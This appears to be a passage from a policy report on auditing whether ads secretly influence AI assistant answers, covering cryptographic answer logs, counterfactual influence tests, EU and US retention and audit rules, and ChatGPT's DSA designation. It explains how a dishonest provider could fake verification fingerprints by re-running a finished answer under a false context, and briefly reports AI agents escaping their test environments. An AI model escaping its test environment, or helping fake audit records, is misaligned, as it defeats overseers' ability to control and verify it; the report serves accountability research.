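| Clean context, weights trained toward advertisers | A clean context | A clean context and the hash of the weights | Full agreement between context, weights and answer |

If the provider logged the sponsor's instruction, even ordinary internal logs can be strong evidence, because a provider has little reason to invent evidence that it broke its own promise. A prompt without the instruction in the same logs would prove much less, since the provider might have deleted the instruction after the complaint. Witnesses rule out such a deletion. In the other three cases, witnesses do not change whether the auditor finds the commercial input, because the answer record never contained evidence of it.

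The auditor has the text of the paid review but cannot tell that it is commercial. Qiu and Mei note that such an answer reads as if no one had paid for it, and that outsiders usually cannot get the ranking scores they would need to detect the payment. With those scores, the auditor could repeat the ranking. Suppose the review had a relevance of 0.70 and a paid bonus of 0.15, so that its total of 0.85 beat a neutral review's 0.80. If the log contains only the total, the auditor has to rerun the scoring software on both pages. Attestation could help if it covers that software and the auditor can read its source code, where the bonus should appear. Otherwise, the best evidence is likely to be brand B's payments. If a contract turns up later, the witnessed log will at least show that the provider committed to a false label when it gave the answer.

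If the provider leaves the ad text out of the record, attestation that covers the final text can reveal the omission. Without attestation, the auditor can run the model on the logged context and look for signs that something is missing.

To allow for rounding, *DiFR* compares the recorded answer token by token with the choices of the auditor's own copy of the model, using the original random seed. In honest runs, the copy picked the recorded token more than 98 per cent of the time, so an answer of 300 tokens might have up to about six harmless mismatches. Rounding should cause mismatches only where two tokens were nearly tied. If ad text missing from the rerun had tipped the original choice toward brand B, the copy might favour a different token by a wide margin. But the same seed might also have led to brand B without the ad, and then the name would match. *DiFR* found that minor deviations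 from the stated setup usually show up only over many tokens, often thousands. It tested changes to precision and sampling, but not missing text.

The provider could also log fingerprints of the model's internal values while it answers. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that such fingerprints detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or precision in its tests, without false alarms. An auditor who recomputed the fingerprints from the clean context should therefore notice if the original context was different.

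*DiFR* points out a way around this. A dishonest provider can take a finished text, run it through the model again with whatever context it wants to claim, and log the fingerprints from that second run. These will match perfectly, because they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. This would make little sense for a provider trying to save money, since it would have to run the calculation it wanted to avoid. But a sponsor's fee could easily cover the cost of the extra run, because reading a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating one.

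If the provider trained the weights to favor advertisers, every check of the answer still succeeds. The correct verdict on the narrow claim about contexts is "supported", although the provider has broken the wider promise. A sudden rise in recommendations for brand B since the previous model version would be suspicious, but new product reviews in the training data could also cause it.

### Estimating whether the input changed the answer

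If the auditor finds the sponsor's instruction, the provider may reply that the model would have recommended brand B anyway. To test that reply, the auditor can use Qiu and Mei's measure of influence:

P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*).

Here *x* is a recommendation of brand B and π is the sponsor's instruction, so the measure is the chance of that recommendation with the instruction minus the chance without it.

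The word "do" means that the auditor adds or removes the instruction and changes nothing else. Comparing past answers with and without the instruction could be misleading. If the provider used the instruction only for people who had already mentioned brand B, those people would have received more recommendations for brand B even without it.

To estimate the influence, the auditor loads the logged model version and runs the logged context many times, with a new random seed each time. The auditor then deletes only the instruction and does the same again. The following numbers are invented:

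| Context | Runs | Recommendations of brand B | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sponsor's instruction | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Without it | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| With a neutral sentence in its place | 200 | 84 | 42% |

The estimated influence is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 30 points. With 800 runs of each context, the interval would narrow to about 15 to 25 points.

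The neutral sentence tests whether the prompt's wording matters in itself. Qiu and Mei cite work by Lin and colleagues in which replacing words in a prompt with synonyms changed how often a model mentioned a target concept, with a difference of up to 78 per cent. In the invented example, the neutral sentence makes little difference, so most of the 20 points probably come from the instruction's content.

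The right comparison is not always obvious, and Qiu and Mei list defining a neutral baseline among the open problems. The auditor could delete the paid review from the context, but without the payment the software would have retrieved another page, which might also praise brand B. Suppose the model recommends brand B 60 per cent of the time with the paid review, 40 per cent with no review and 52 per cent with the page that would have come next. The payment then accounts for 8 percentage points, rather than the 20 found by deleting the review. If the model's weights were trained to favour advertisers, there is nothing to delete from the context, and the auditor would need a model trained the same way except for the commercial part, which the provider may never have made.

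The auditor should also count how often each competitor appears, because an instruction might leave the rate for brand B unchanged but stop the model from mentioning a cheaper competitor. Qiu and Mei warn that common measures of answer quality detect false statements much better than missing alternatives.

Longer conversations are harder to rerun. If the instruction affected the first answer, it may also have affected what the user asked next. The auditor can repeat the user's recorded messages, but cannot know what the user would have typed after a different first answer.

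Even with perfect estimates of the two rates, we could not tell what caused this user's recommendation. Out of 100 runs with the instruction, 60 recommend brand B, compared with 40 without it. At most 40 of those 60 would have recommended brand B anyway, so the instruction changed the recommendation in at least 20, or a third. It could have changed all 60, if the 40 runs that recommend brand B without the instruction are the same 40 that recommend something else with it. The chance that the instruction changed this user's recommendation is therefore between 33 and 100 per cent, and more runs would not narrow that range.

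If the log includes the random number behind the original choice, the auditor could repeat that draw without the instruction, but the result would depend on how the software uses random numbers. Suppose the software chooses between brands A and B by drawing a number from 0 to 1, and it draws 0.3. With the instruction, it assigns 0 to 0.6 to brand B and the rest to brand A, so it picks brand B. Without the instruction, it might assign 0 to 0.4 to brand B and the rest to brand A, and 0.3 would still lead to brand B. If it always puts the likelier brand first, it would instead assign 0 to 0.6 to brand A, and 0.3 would lead to brand A. Both versions of the software give each brand the same probability, but the auditor would conclude that the instruction changed the answer only in the second version.

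## How long records are kept, and what deletion does to them

In the mattress example, the auditor could open the provider's commitments three months after the answer because the provider still had the text and the secret random numbers used to make them. If the provider had deleted the text and numbers, the auditor would have seen only hashes. Some laws require companies to keep certain records for a minimum period, but few cover an ordinary shopping answer, and data protection law often requires companies to delete personal data.

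### Logs of high-risk AI systems

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention system prompts, model versions or ads.

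Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organizations that use a high-risk system in their work.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Recommending salsa or a mattress is not a high-risk use, so these rules will not cover ordinary shopping answers.

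The same regulation lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to retain data that it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. This power covers systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's promise about ads is not a duty under the act, so the AI Office would need to suspect a violation of the act itself, such as a breach of its ban on harmful manipulation. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to penalize a company, but a company that keeps its logs for only the minimum six months could delete the evidence long before that deadline.

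### Public ad archives

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers ads for ordinary products. But its archive rule applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Whether the rule covers an assistant's ads depends on that designation.

Article 39, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, requires these services to keep a searchable public archive of their ads. An ad must stay in the archive while the service shows it and for one year after its last appearance. The table lists the required fields, with an invented ad for running shoes as an example.

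| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) Content of the ad, including the product or brand and the subject | Picture and text of an ad for brand B's running shoes |
| (b) Person or company on whose behalf the ad appears | Brand B |
| (c) Whoever paid for the ad, if different | A marketing agency |
| (d) Period during which the ad appeared | 3 January to 15 March 2028 |
| (e) Whether the ad targeted particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people | Adults in France |
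| (f) Commercial content that users of the service published and declared as such | None |
| (g) Number of people reached, with totals by country for targeted groups | 400,000, all in France |

None of these fields identifies a conversation, an answer or the moment when a particular person saw the ad. An auditor could confirm that brand B was advertising on the day of a disputed answer, but not that its ad appeared below that answer or that the model had read it. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw an ad, so a provider could not add links to their conversations to it. Those links would have to be in a confidential ad-decision record.

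If a service removes an ad because it appears to be illegal or to violate the service's terms, the archive must omit the ad's content, the advertiser and the payer, and include information about the removal instead.

### Political ads and stockbrokers' records

The EU's political advertising regulation, (EU) 2024/900, requires publishers to keep the transparency notices that accompany political ads for much longer, seven years after last publishing them. The regulation does not cover an ad for running shoes, and OpenAI currently allows no political advertising in ChatGPT.

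The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 is a useful model because it regulates how stockbrokers store records as well as how long they keep them. They must keep many account and transaction records for six years and business correspondence for three. The rule used to require them to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and can restore the original.

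Rule 17a-4 covers brokers' records, not shopping advice from a general assistant. A similar rule for assistants would make it much riskier for a provider to edit an old record. But copying the original requirement that nobody be able to erase records would conflict with users' right to have their conversations deleted.

### Limits on keeping personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need them for a specific purpose. It also gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances, with exceptions, for example when another law requires a company to keep the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, cites EU rules on money laundering as an example of such a law in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*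 (2026). Those rules require companies to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer relationship ends.

The retention laws above give a provider no comparable reason to keep shopping conversations. The provider would have to choose its own retention period and justify it, perhaps by how long users need to complain and auditors need to investigate.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users delete their ads data, which includes the ads they have seen or interacted with and the topics OpenAI uses to personalize ads. OpenAI then stops using the data to show ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. It does not say how long it keeps ads data that a user does not delete. Deleting ads data does not delete any chats, so an auditor might find the complete answer but no record of the ad below it. Users can view their ad history before deleting it, so someone who suspected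 that an ad had influenced an answer could save a copy.

Much of what an auditor needs is not about users. System prompt templates, ad policies and scoring rules contain little or no personal data, so a provider could usually keep them for years. The weights of an 800-gigabyte model would also be cheap to store, although weights can sometimes contain personal data from training.

### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations

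In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted access to ChatGPT's output logs.

At a hearing in January, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused the news organizations' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs. She asked OpenAI whether it could set aside the conversations that users wanted to delete, or anonymize them. OpenAI objected to preserving everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws in the United States and abroad. The news organizations later renewed their request, arguing that the volume of deleted conversations was significant.

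Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and set aside all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve the data without a court order. The law firm Duane Morris reports in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court refused days later to reconsider or narrow the order.

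MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that the court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reports that Judge Wang approved a plan in August to examine a sample of them.

The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted data. That duty ended as of 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving the output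 logs of accounts connected with a list of web domains, wherever their users were.

The general duty lasted about four and a half months and ended more than four months before OpenAI began testing ads. The order therefore preserved no deleted answers from the period when ChatGPT carried ads, except those from the listed accounts. It also applied only to output logs, so it did not require OpenAI to keep the system prompt or other inputs behind an answer.

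Conversations that users do not delete can last much longer. In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A user with a complaint about one answer would probably not get such a broad order, and might not need one. US courts can penalize a company that loses electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, and the October agreement left this rule in place. A user who credibly threatened to sue could therefore oblige the provider to keep the relevant conversation if it still existed.

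### How a log can survive deletion

An append-only log can coexist with deletion if the provider keeps the text outside it. The log contains only commitments, while an ordinary database holds the conversations and the secret random numbers. When a user deletes a conversation, the provider does the following:

1. Delete the text and its random numbers from the database, and from backups as they expire.
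2. Leave the commitments in the log.
3. Add a log entry with the date of the deletion and the reason for it.

The log's proofs still work after the provider deletes a record's text, because they rely on hashes. In the earlier tree of eight records, the inclusion proof for record 5 uses a6, the hash of record 6. The provider could delete everything about record 6 except a6, and an auditor could still check record 5. If the provider deleted a6 as well, it could no longer produce that proof.

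Deletion has to cover the random number as well as the text. If a provider erased only "Leeds" from a user's record, anyone with the random number could still find the city by guessing, as with a plain hash.

A provider could also encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key to erase the record. This works well for backups because any forgotten copies also become unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system would allow this, since it can give every event a separate key.

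To save space, a provider might calculate all of a user's random numbers from one master number. It could then erase the user's entire history by destroying the master number, but it could not securely erase a single conversation, because it could recalculate the deleted numbers from the master number. Independent random numbers avoid this problem and take up little space. With ten commitments per answer and 32 bytes per number, a billion answers a day would require 320 gigabytes of storage per day.

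### Whether a hash is still personal data

The EDPB's guidelines partly exclude blockchains that a single organization runs for its own use, so they apply to a provider's log mostly by analogy. They are still helpful because the EDPB considers the same techniques and suggests that its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that contains personal data.

The EDPB considers encrypted personal data to be personal data. It takes the same view of *salted hashes*, which include the hash-based commitments described earlier. As long as the provider has the text and the random number, it can connect the hash to a person. The GDPR therefore applies to most of the commitments in an answer log.

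According to the EDPB, once the provider deletes the text and the random number, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the hash function remains secure and the number was well chosen and never leaked. The EDPB is more confident about *perfectly hiding* commitments, which it considers useless once the provider has deleted the data and the number.

A *Pedersen commitment*, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, is perfectly hiding. To commit to a value *m*, the provider picks a random number *r* and calculates

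*C* = *g*ᵐ · *h*ʳ mod *p*,

where *g*, *h* and *p* are public numbers and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Take *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and *p* = 23, and let 1 mean "sponsor instruction present" and 0 mean "absent". If the provider commits to 1 with *r* = 5, it gets 2 × 243 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3. Committing to 0 with *r* = 1 also gives 3. Once the provider has destroyed *r*, even unlimited computing power cannot reveal which value it committed to.

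With numbers this small, the provider could cheat by choosing the answer that suited it. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method lets an ordinary computer find a second *r* that works. A provider with a powerful quantum computer could find one and then open an old commitment to "present" as "absent". Hashes should resist quantum computers much better. A provider choosing between these commitments and hashes has to weigh the privacy of deleted records against the reliability of those it keeps.

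The EDPB's advice on hashes is not entirely consistent. It recommends using a keyed hash or a commitment to prove that data stored elsewhere exist, but later advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. It also rejects the argument that deletion is technically impossible and does not accept the lifetime of a blockchain as a default retention period. If a provider has not planned for deletion, it may have to delete the whole chain.

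The final guidelines in EDPB (2026) count transaction identifiers as personal data when someone could reasonably use them to identify a person. During the consultation, the EDPB received suggestions to exclude these identifiers from the definition even if they could single someone out. Under the final guidelines, a provider that deletes a conversation but keeps a list matching receipt numbers to user accounts has not made the log entry anonymous.

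The rules may become clearer. The EDPB is also consulting on draft guidelines on anonymization, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

### What an auditor can still prove after deletion

If the provider destroys all the data behind a record, the auditor can still prove that the record existed by the date of a given tree head and that nobody has changed its hash since. The EDPB similarly describes an anonymized blockchain entry as one that has lost its meaning but still helps to verify other entries.

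An auditor can learn more after a deletion if the provider committed to each part of the context separately. The system prompt template and the model version are the same for many users, so the provider can delete a user's messages and memories but keep what it needs to open the commitments to the template and version. If the template contained an instruction to recommend brand B, the auditor can still show that a commercial input was present. Otherwise, the auditor cannot rule one out, because the deleted memories or web pages might have contained one.

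The user may have better evidence than the provider. If the user's app saved the answer, the receipt and the random number for the output, the auditor can open the commitment to the output and prove exactly what the assistant wrote. The app could also save the rest of the context before the user deletes the conversation. The provider could keep its system prompt secret by encrypting it so that only an independent auditor could read it.

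A dishonest provider might delete a record because it contained a sponsor's instruction, then attribute the deletion to the user. The deletion entry would show when the record was deleted, but the reason recorded there could be false. The auditor could look for suspicious patterns in the ad-decision records, which might be kept after their personal fields are deleted. If the provider had deleted 5 per cent of all conversations but 20 per cent of those that carried brand B's ads, it would need to explain the difference.

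Deletion also weakens random checks. If users have deleted the contents of 5 per cent of the records in a sample of 3,000, the auditor cannot check 150 of them. Replacing them with other records would be reasonable only if deleted answers were no more likely to contain commercial inputs than the rest. It would be better to draw a new sample every week and open the records immediately, before users have deleted many of them.

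A provider cannot prove, in the ordinary sense, that it has deleted data, because it could have kept a secret copy of the text or the random numbers. A user who asks for erasure has to trust the provider, as with any other database.

### A complaint after eight months

In an invented example, a user in France asks an assistant for running shoes on 1 February 2028. The assistant recommends brand B and shows the brand's ad below the answer. The ad runs for the last time on 15 March. On 1 April the user deletes the conversation and the ads data, and the provider removes both by 1 May. The user complains on 1 October, eight months after the answer.

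The table assumes that the EU has designated the service as very large and that the provider runs a witnessed log with separate commitments.

| Rule or practice | Does it cover this answer? | Retention period | What survives on 1 October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | No, it is not a high-risk use | At least six months | Nothing required; even a high-risk system's logs could have gone after 1 August |
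| Digital Services Act, Article 39 | Only the ad | One year after the ad's last appearance | The ad, advertiser, payer and dates, until 15 March 2029 |
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Seven years after last publication | Nothing required |
| US Rule 17a-4 | No | Three or six years | Nothing required; a broker's message from the same day would survive |
| Deletion of ads data, on OpenAI's terms | Yes | Up to 30 days after the request | Nothing |
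| Ads data, if the user had not deleted them | Yes | None stated by OpenAI | Uncertain |
| Witnessed log | Yes, voluntarily | Set by the provider | The commitments, including a template and model version that the provider can still open |
| User's own copy | Yes | As long as the user keeps it | The answer, receipt and random number |
| Court order or AI Office order | Only if someone obtains one | Set by the order | Nothing that the provider deleted before the order |

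The auditor can use the archive to confirm that brand B was advertising when the assistant gave the answer, and the log to identify the model version and template. If neither the template nor any other surviving input favored brand B, the auditor still cannot determine whether a commercial input was present.

If the user had deleted nothing, the outcome would have depended on the provider's retention policy. A provider that kept complete records for six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, would have deleted them two months before the complaint. One that kept them for a year, the period Article 39 requires after an ad last appears, could still have opened the whole record. At the earlier estimate of 11.5 terabytes a day, a year of ad-decision records would total about 4.2 petabytes.

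## Who may inspect the records, and what audits have found

Auditors can use complete records only if they have the right to read them. For ChatGPT, that right is about to expand in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine* under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI will have to pay for yearly audits, give outside researchers access and publish an archive of its ads.

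Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives the end of December as the start of these duties, while the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have opened an ad archive or named an auditor.

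### Answers given without a web search

The designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search.

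It is unclear whether the DSA's strictest duties also cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compares it with Snapchat's designation, which covered social networking but not messaging. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* reports that Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped prepare the DSA, has warned that the chatbot carries risks the strictest duties do not cover.

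Whether ChatGPT searched the web could determine whether anyone examines the disputed mattress recommendation. If the model recommended brand B from its weights and system prompt alone, OpenAI could argue that the answer was not a search result and was therefore outside the auditor's remit. The user may not have chosen whether to search. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, explains that ChatGPT automatically selects which questions need the live web. Two people could ask the same question and receive answers with different legal status, so an answer record should include whether a search took place.

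There is a reasonable case for a broader reading, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be one. The Commission likewise claims the power to investigate any related system "where applicable". Even on the narrow reading, an inspector examining answers that used search would see the model and system prompt behind them. If ChatGPT used the same prompt for other answers, the inspector would also see any sponsor's instruction in it. But on that reading, the inspector could miss an instruction that the software added only when ChatGPT did not search.

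Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine also leaves a gap in the advertising rules. The DSA bans online platforms from targeting ads with sensitive personal data, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature* notes that the ban may not apply to search engines. The EU may revisit this. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission is evaluating the DSA, including which services it covers, and aims to finish by November 2027.

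### What auditors, researchers and inspectors can demand

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly independent audit at the company's expense. OpenAI must give the auditor access to all relevant data and answer questions. But the auditor checks compliance with the DSA, which has no rule that ads must not influence answers. OpenAI's promise that they don't would fall under the audit indirectly, through Article 34. That article requires OpenAI to assess risks to consumer protection, among other things, and to consider how its system for selecting and presenting ads affects those risks. An auditor could reasonably ask how OpenAI knows that ad data do not reach the model, and request system prompts, model versions and access logs as evidence. An auditor could also accept a written description of the safeguards instead.

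Article 40 provides for two kinds of researcher access. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national authority can request internal data to study *systemic risks*, meaning broad harms to society or users. For ChatGPT, that authority is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, give data on ad targeting and prices as examples of what researchers may request, so researchers could plausibly request ad-decision records. System prompts and training records would be harder to get because OpenAI can ask the authority to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers would also have to study a general risk, such as bias toward advertisers across many shopping answers, and could not use the procedure just to settle one person's complaint.

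Article 40(12) opens publicly accessible data to a wider group, including researchers at non-profit organizations. This is valuable on a social network, where most posts are public. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so the provision would yield little beyond what OpenAI already publishes.

The Commission has the broadest powers. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms and data handling. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts to help, and require a company to keep all documents the Commission considers necessary to assess compliance. An Article 72 order could include the system prompts, model versions and ad decisions behind an assistant's answers, which the US court order preserving ChatGPT's output logs did not.

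| Power | Who sees the records | System prompts and model versions | Ad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | A firm that OpenAI hires | Where they bear on a duty under the DSA | The archive certainly, the auction if it bears on a risk |
| Vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Researchers approved by a national authority | Possible, but OpenAI can object | Likely, for research on systemic risks |
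| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Qualifying researchers, including non-profits | Only published ones | Only what is publicly visible |
| Inspection (Article 69) | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes, in a matter under the DSA | Yes, in a matter under the DSA |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes, and it can order OpenAI to keep them | Yes, and it can order OpenAI to keep them |

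The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1 per cent for supplying incorrect or misleading information, so a company that supplied a falsified record would risk a separate fine. However, none of these articles requires OpenAI to create answer records or commit to them in an append-only log, and inspectors cannot copy a context that OpenAI has already discarded.

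The Commission has separately questioned AI companies under the AI Act. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission first asked the largest companies how outside experts test their models and how they monitor them after release. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. None of the reported questions concerned ads. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This matters for any audit because a company cannot report or hand over a record of something it never noticed.

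### The X decision and other tests of ad archives

Ad archives are the closest thing to a public record of ad decisions, and several have been poor. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for misleading verification badges, obstacles to researchers and a deficient ad archive. The Commission said the archive lacked essential information, including the content and topic of ads and the legal entity paying for them, and that long processing delays made it hard to use.

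An auditor investigating brand B would need exactly those fields to confirm that it was advertising at the time. The case also took almost two years, so an ad that last ran when the Commission opened its investigation could have been removed from the archive a year before the decision.

On the same day, the Commission closed a similar complaint against TikTok without a fine. It had opened the case in February 2024 and published preliminary findings in May 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising*. TikTok made binding commitments to show each ad in full, including the web addresses it links to, and to update its archive faster, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports.

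Six months later, from 2 to 8 June 2026, the German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband tested the archives of AliExpress, Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Zalando by looking up randomly chosen ads. None of the seven fully met the requirements, according to etailment's *DSA-Werbearchive* (2026). Search worked only partly or not at all, and some entries were incomplete or wrong. X had already been fined by then, but TikTok may still have been carrying out its commitments.

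The federation wants every ad to link directly to its archive entry. A user who suspected that an ad had influenced an answer could save the link that day and use it months later to identify the ad without searching by brand name.

Numbers in the archives can be too vague to analyze. The Austrian institute ÖIAT's *Werbearchive im Stresstest* criticizes reach figures given in bands such as 1,000 to 10,000. It also found that getting Google's figures for the whole EU requires 27 separate queries, one for each country.

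OpenAI's archive will raise a problem that these archives did not have, because advertisers on ChatGPT supply *context hints*, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products might be relevant. Article 39 requires an archive to disclose the main criteria used to target "particular groups of recipients". Olaizola Rosenblat warns that OpenAI could argue it need not disclose context hints because they describe conversations, not people. She wants the Commission to issue guidelines that include them among these criteria. If the archive disclosed the hints, the public could see whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about back pain.

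The Commission may settle this soon. In November it invited evidence for technical guidelines on ad archives, with a deadline of 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation*.

DSA enforcement so far gives companies some reason to take their time. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of violations under the DSA but only three fines, totalling €870 million. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harm from their ad systems work. The consulting firm AWO wrote the study, according to *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*. Vermeulen and Lemoine work for AWO, so their analysis and the study are not independent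 of each other.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly audit, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate deceptive claims. A false statement that ads do not influence answers could be illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act if it was likely to affect consumers' decisions. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, which could include system prompts, model versions and ad-decision records. It could investigate such a statement directly, while the DSA's auditors can examine it only when checking compliance with other duties. However, the FTC usually investigates after something has gone wrong, and it too depends on the records the company has kept.

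On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios described the inquiry as one into AI safety, so it may not cover ads. An earlier FTC inquiry was more closely related to ads. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to report on chatbots that act as companions, and one of its questions was how the companies make money from users' engagement.

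State proposals also concentrate on safety. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify that AI developers manage serious risks, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Illinois' SB 315 targets the safety practices of companies developing the most capable models. An auditor working on either subject might ask for the model version and system prompt, but would have little reason to check whether the prompt favored a hotel chain.

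California's AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, not AI systems. It would create a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The bill would not require advertising audits, but it could make them more trustworthy if another law or contract required them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, agreed to a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is about "super intelligence" and could not be enforced in court. A company could ask its auditor under the accord to examine advertising as well, but users could not require this.

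TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI has also arranged for two ad-measurement companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to test whether ChatGPT keeps ads out of unsuitable conversations. The tests will use a simulated environment to protect the privacy of real conversations. They can reassure an advertiser that does not want its logo under a message about grief, but they cannot establish what happened in any real conversation, and they do not test whether an ad affected the answer above it.

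### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI will choose and pay its own auditor under the DSA. Under Article 37, the fee cannot depend on the result, the same firm cannot do the audit for more than ten years in a row, and it cannot sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit. These rules limit the obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict.

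How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect the accuracy of their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a field experiment with 473 of these factories and changed the arrangement for about half of them. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their emissions.

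The researchers changed several things at once, so the central fund may explain only part of the improvement. Checking for commercial inputs is also much less routine than measuring smoke. But a regulator could easily copy the arrangement by picking the auditor, collecting the fee from the provider and having a second firm reopen some of the same commitments. With an append-only log, the second firm could be certain it was looking at the same records.

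Article 72 of the DSA already lets the Commission appoint its own experts, and the DSA also lets it charge very large services a supervision fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income from the year before. Companies that made a loss pay nothing, and OpenAI could be one of them.

An independent auditor can still miss problems if it relies on what the company says. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC found that Facebook's controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

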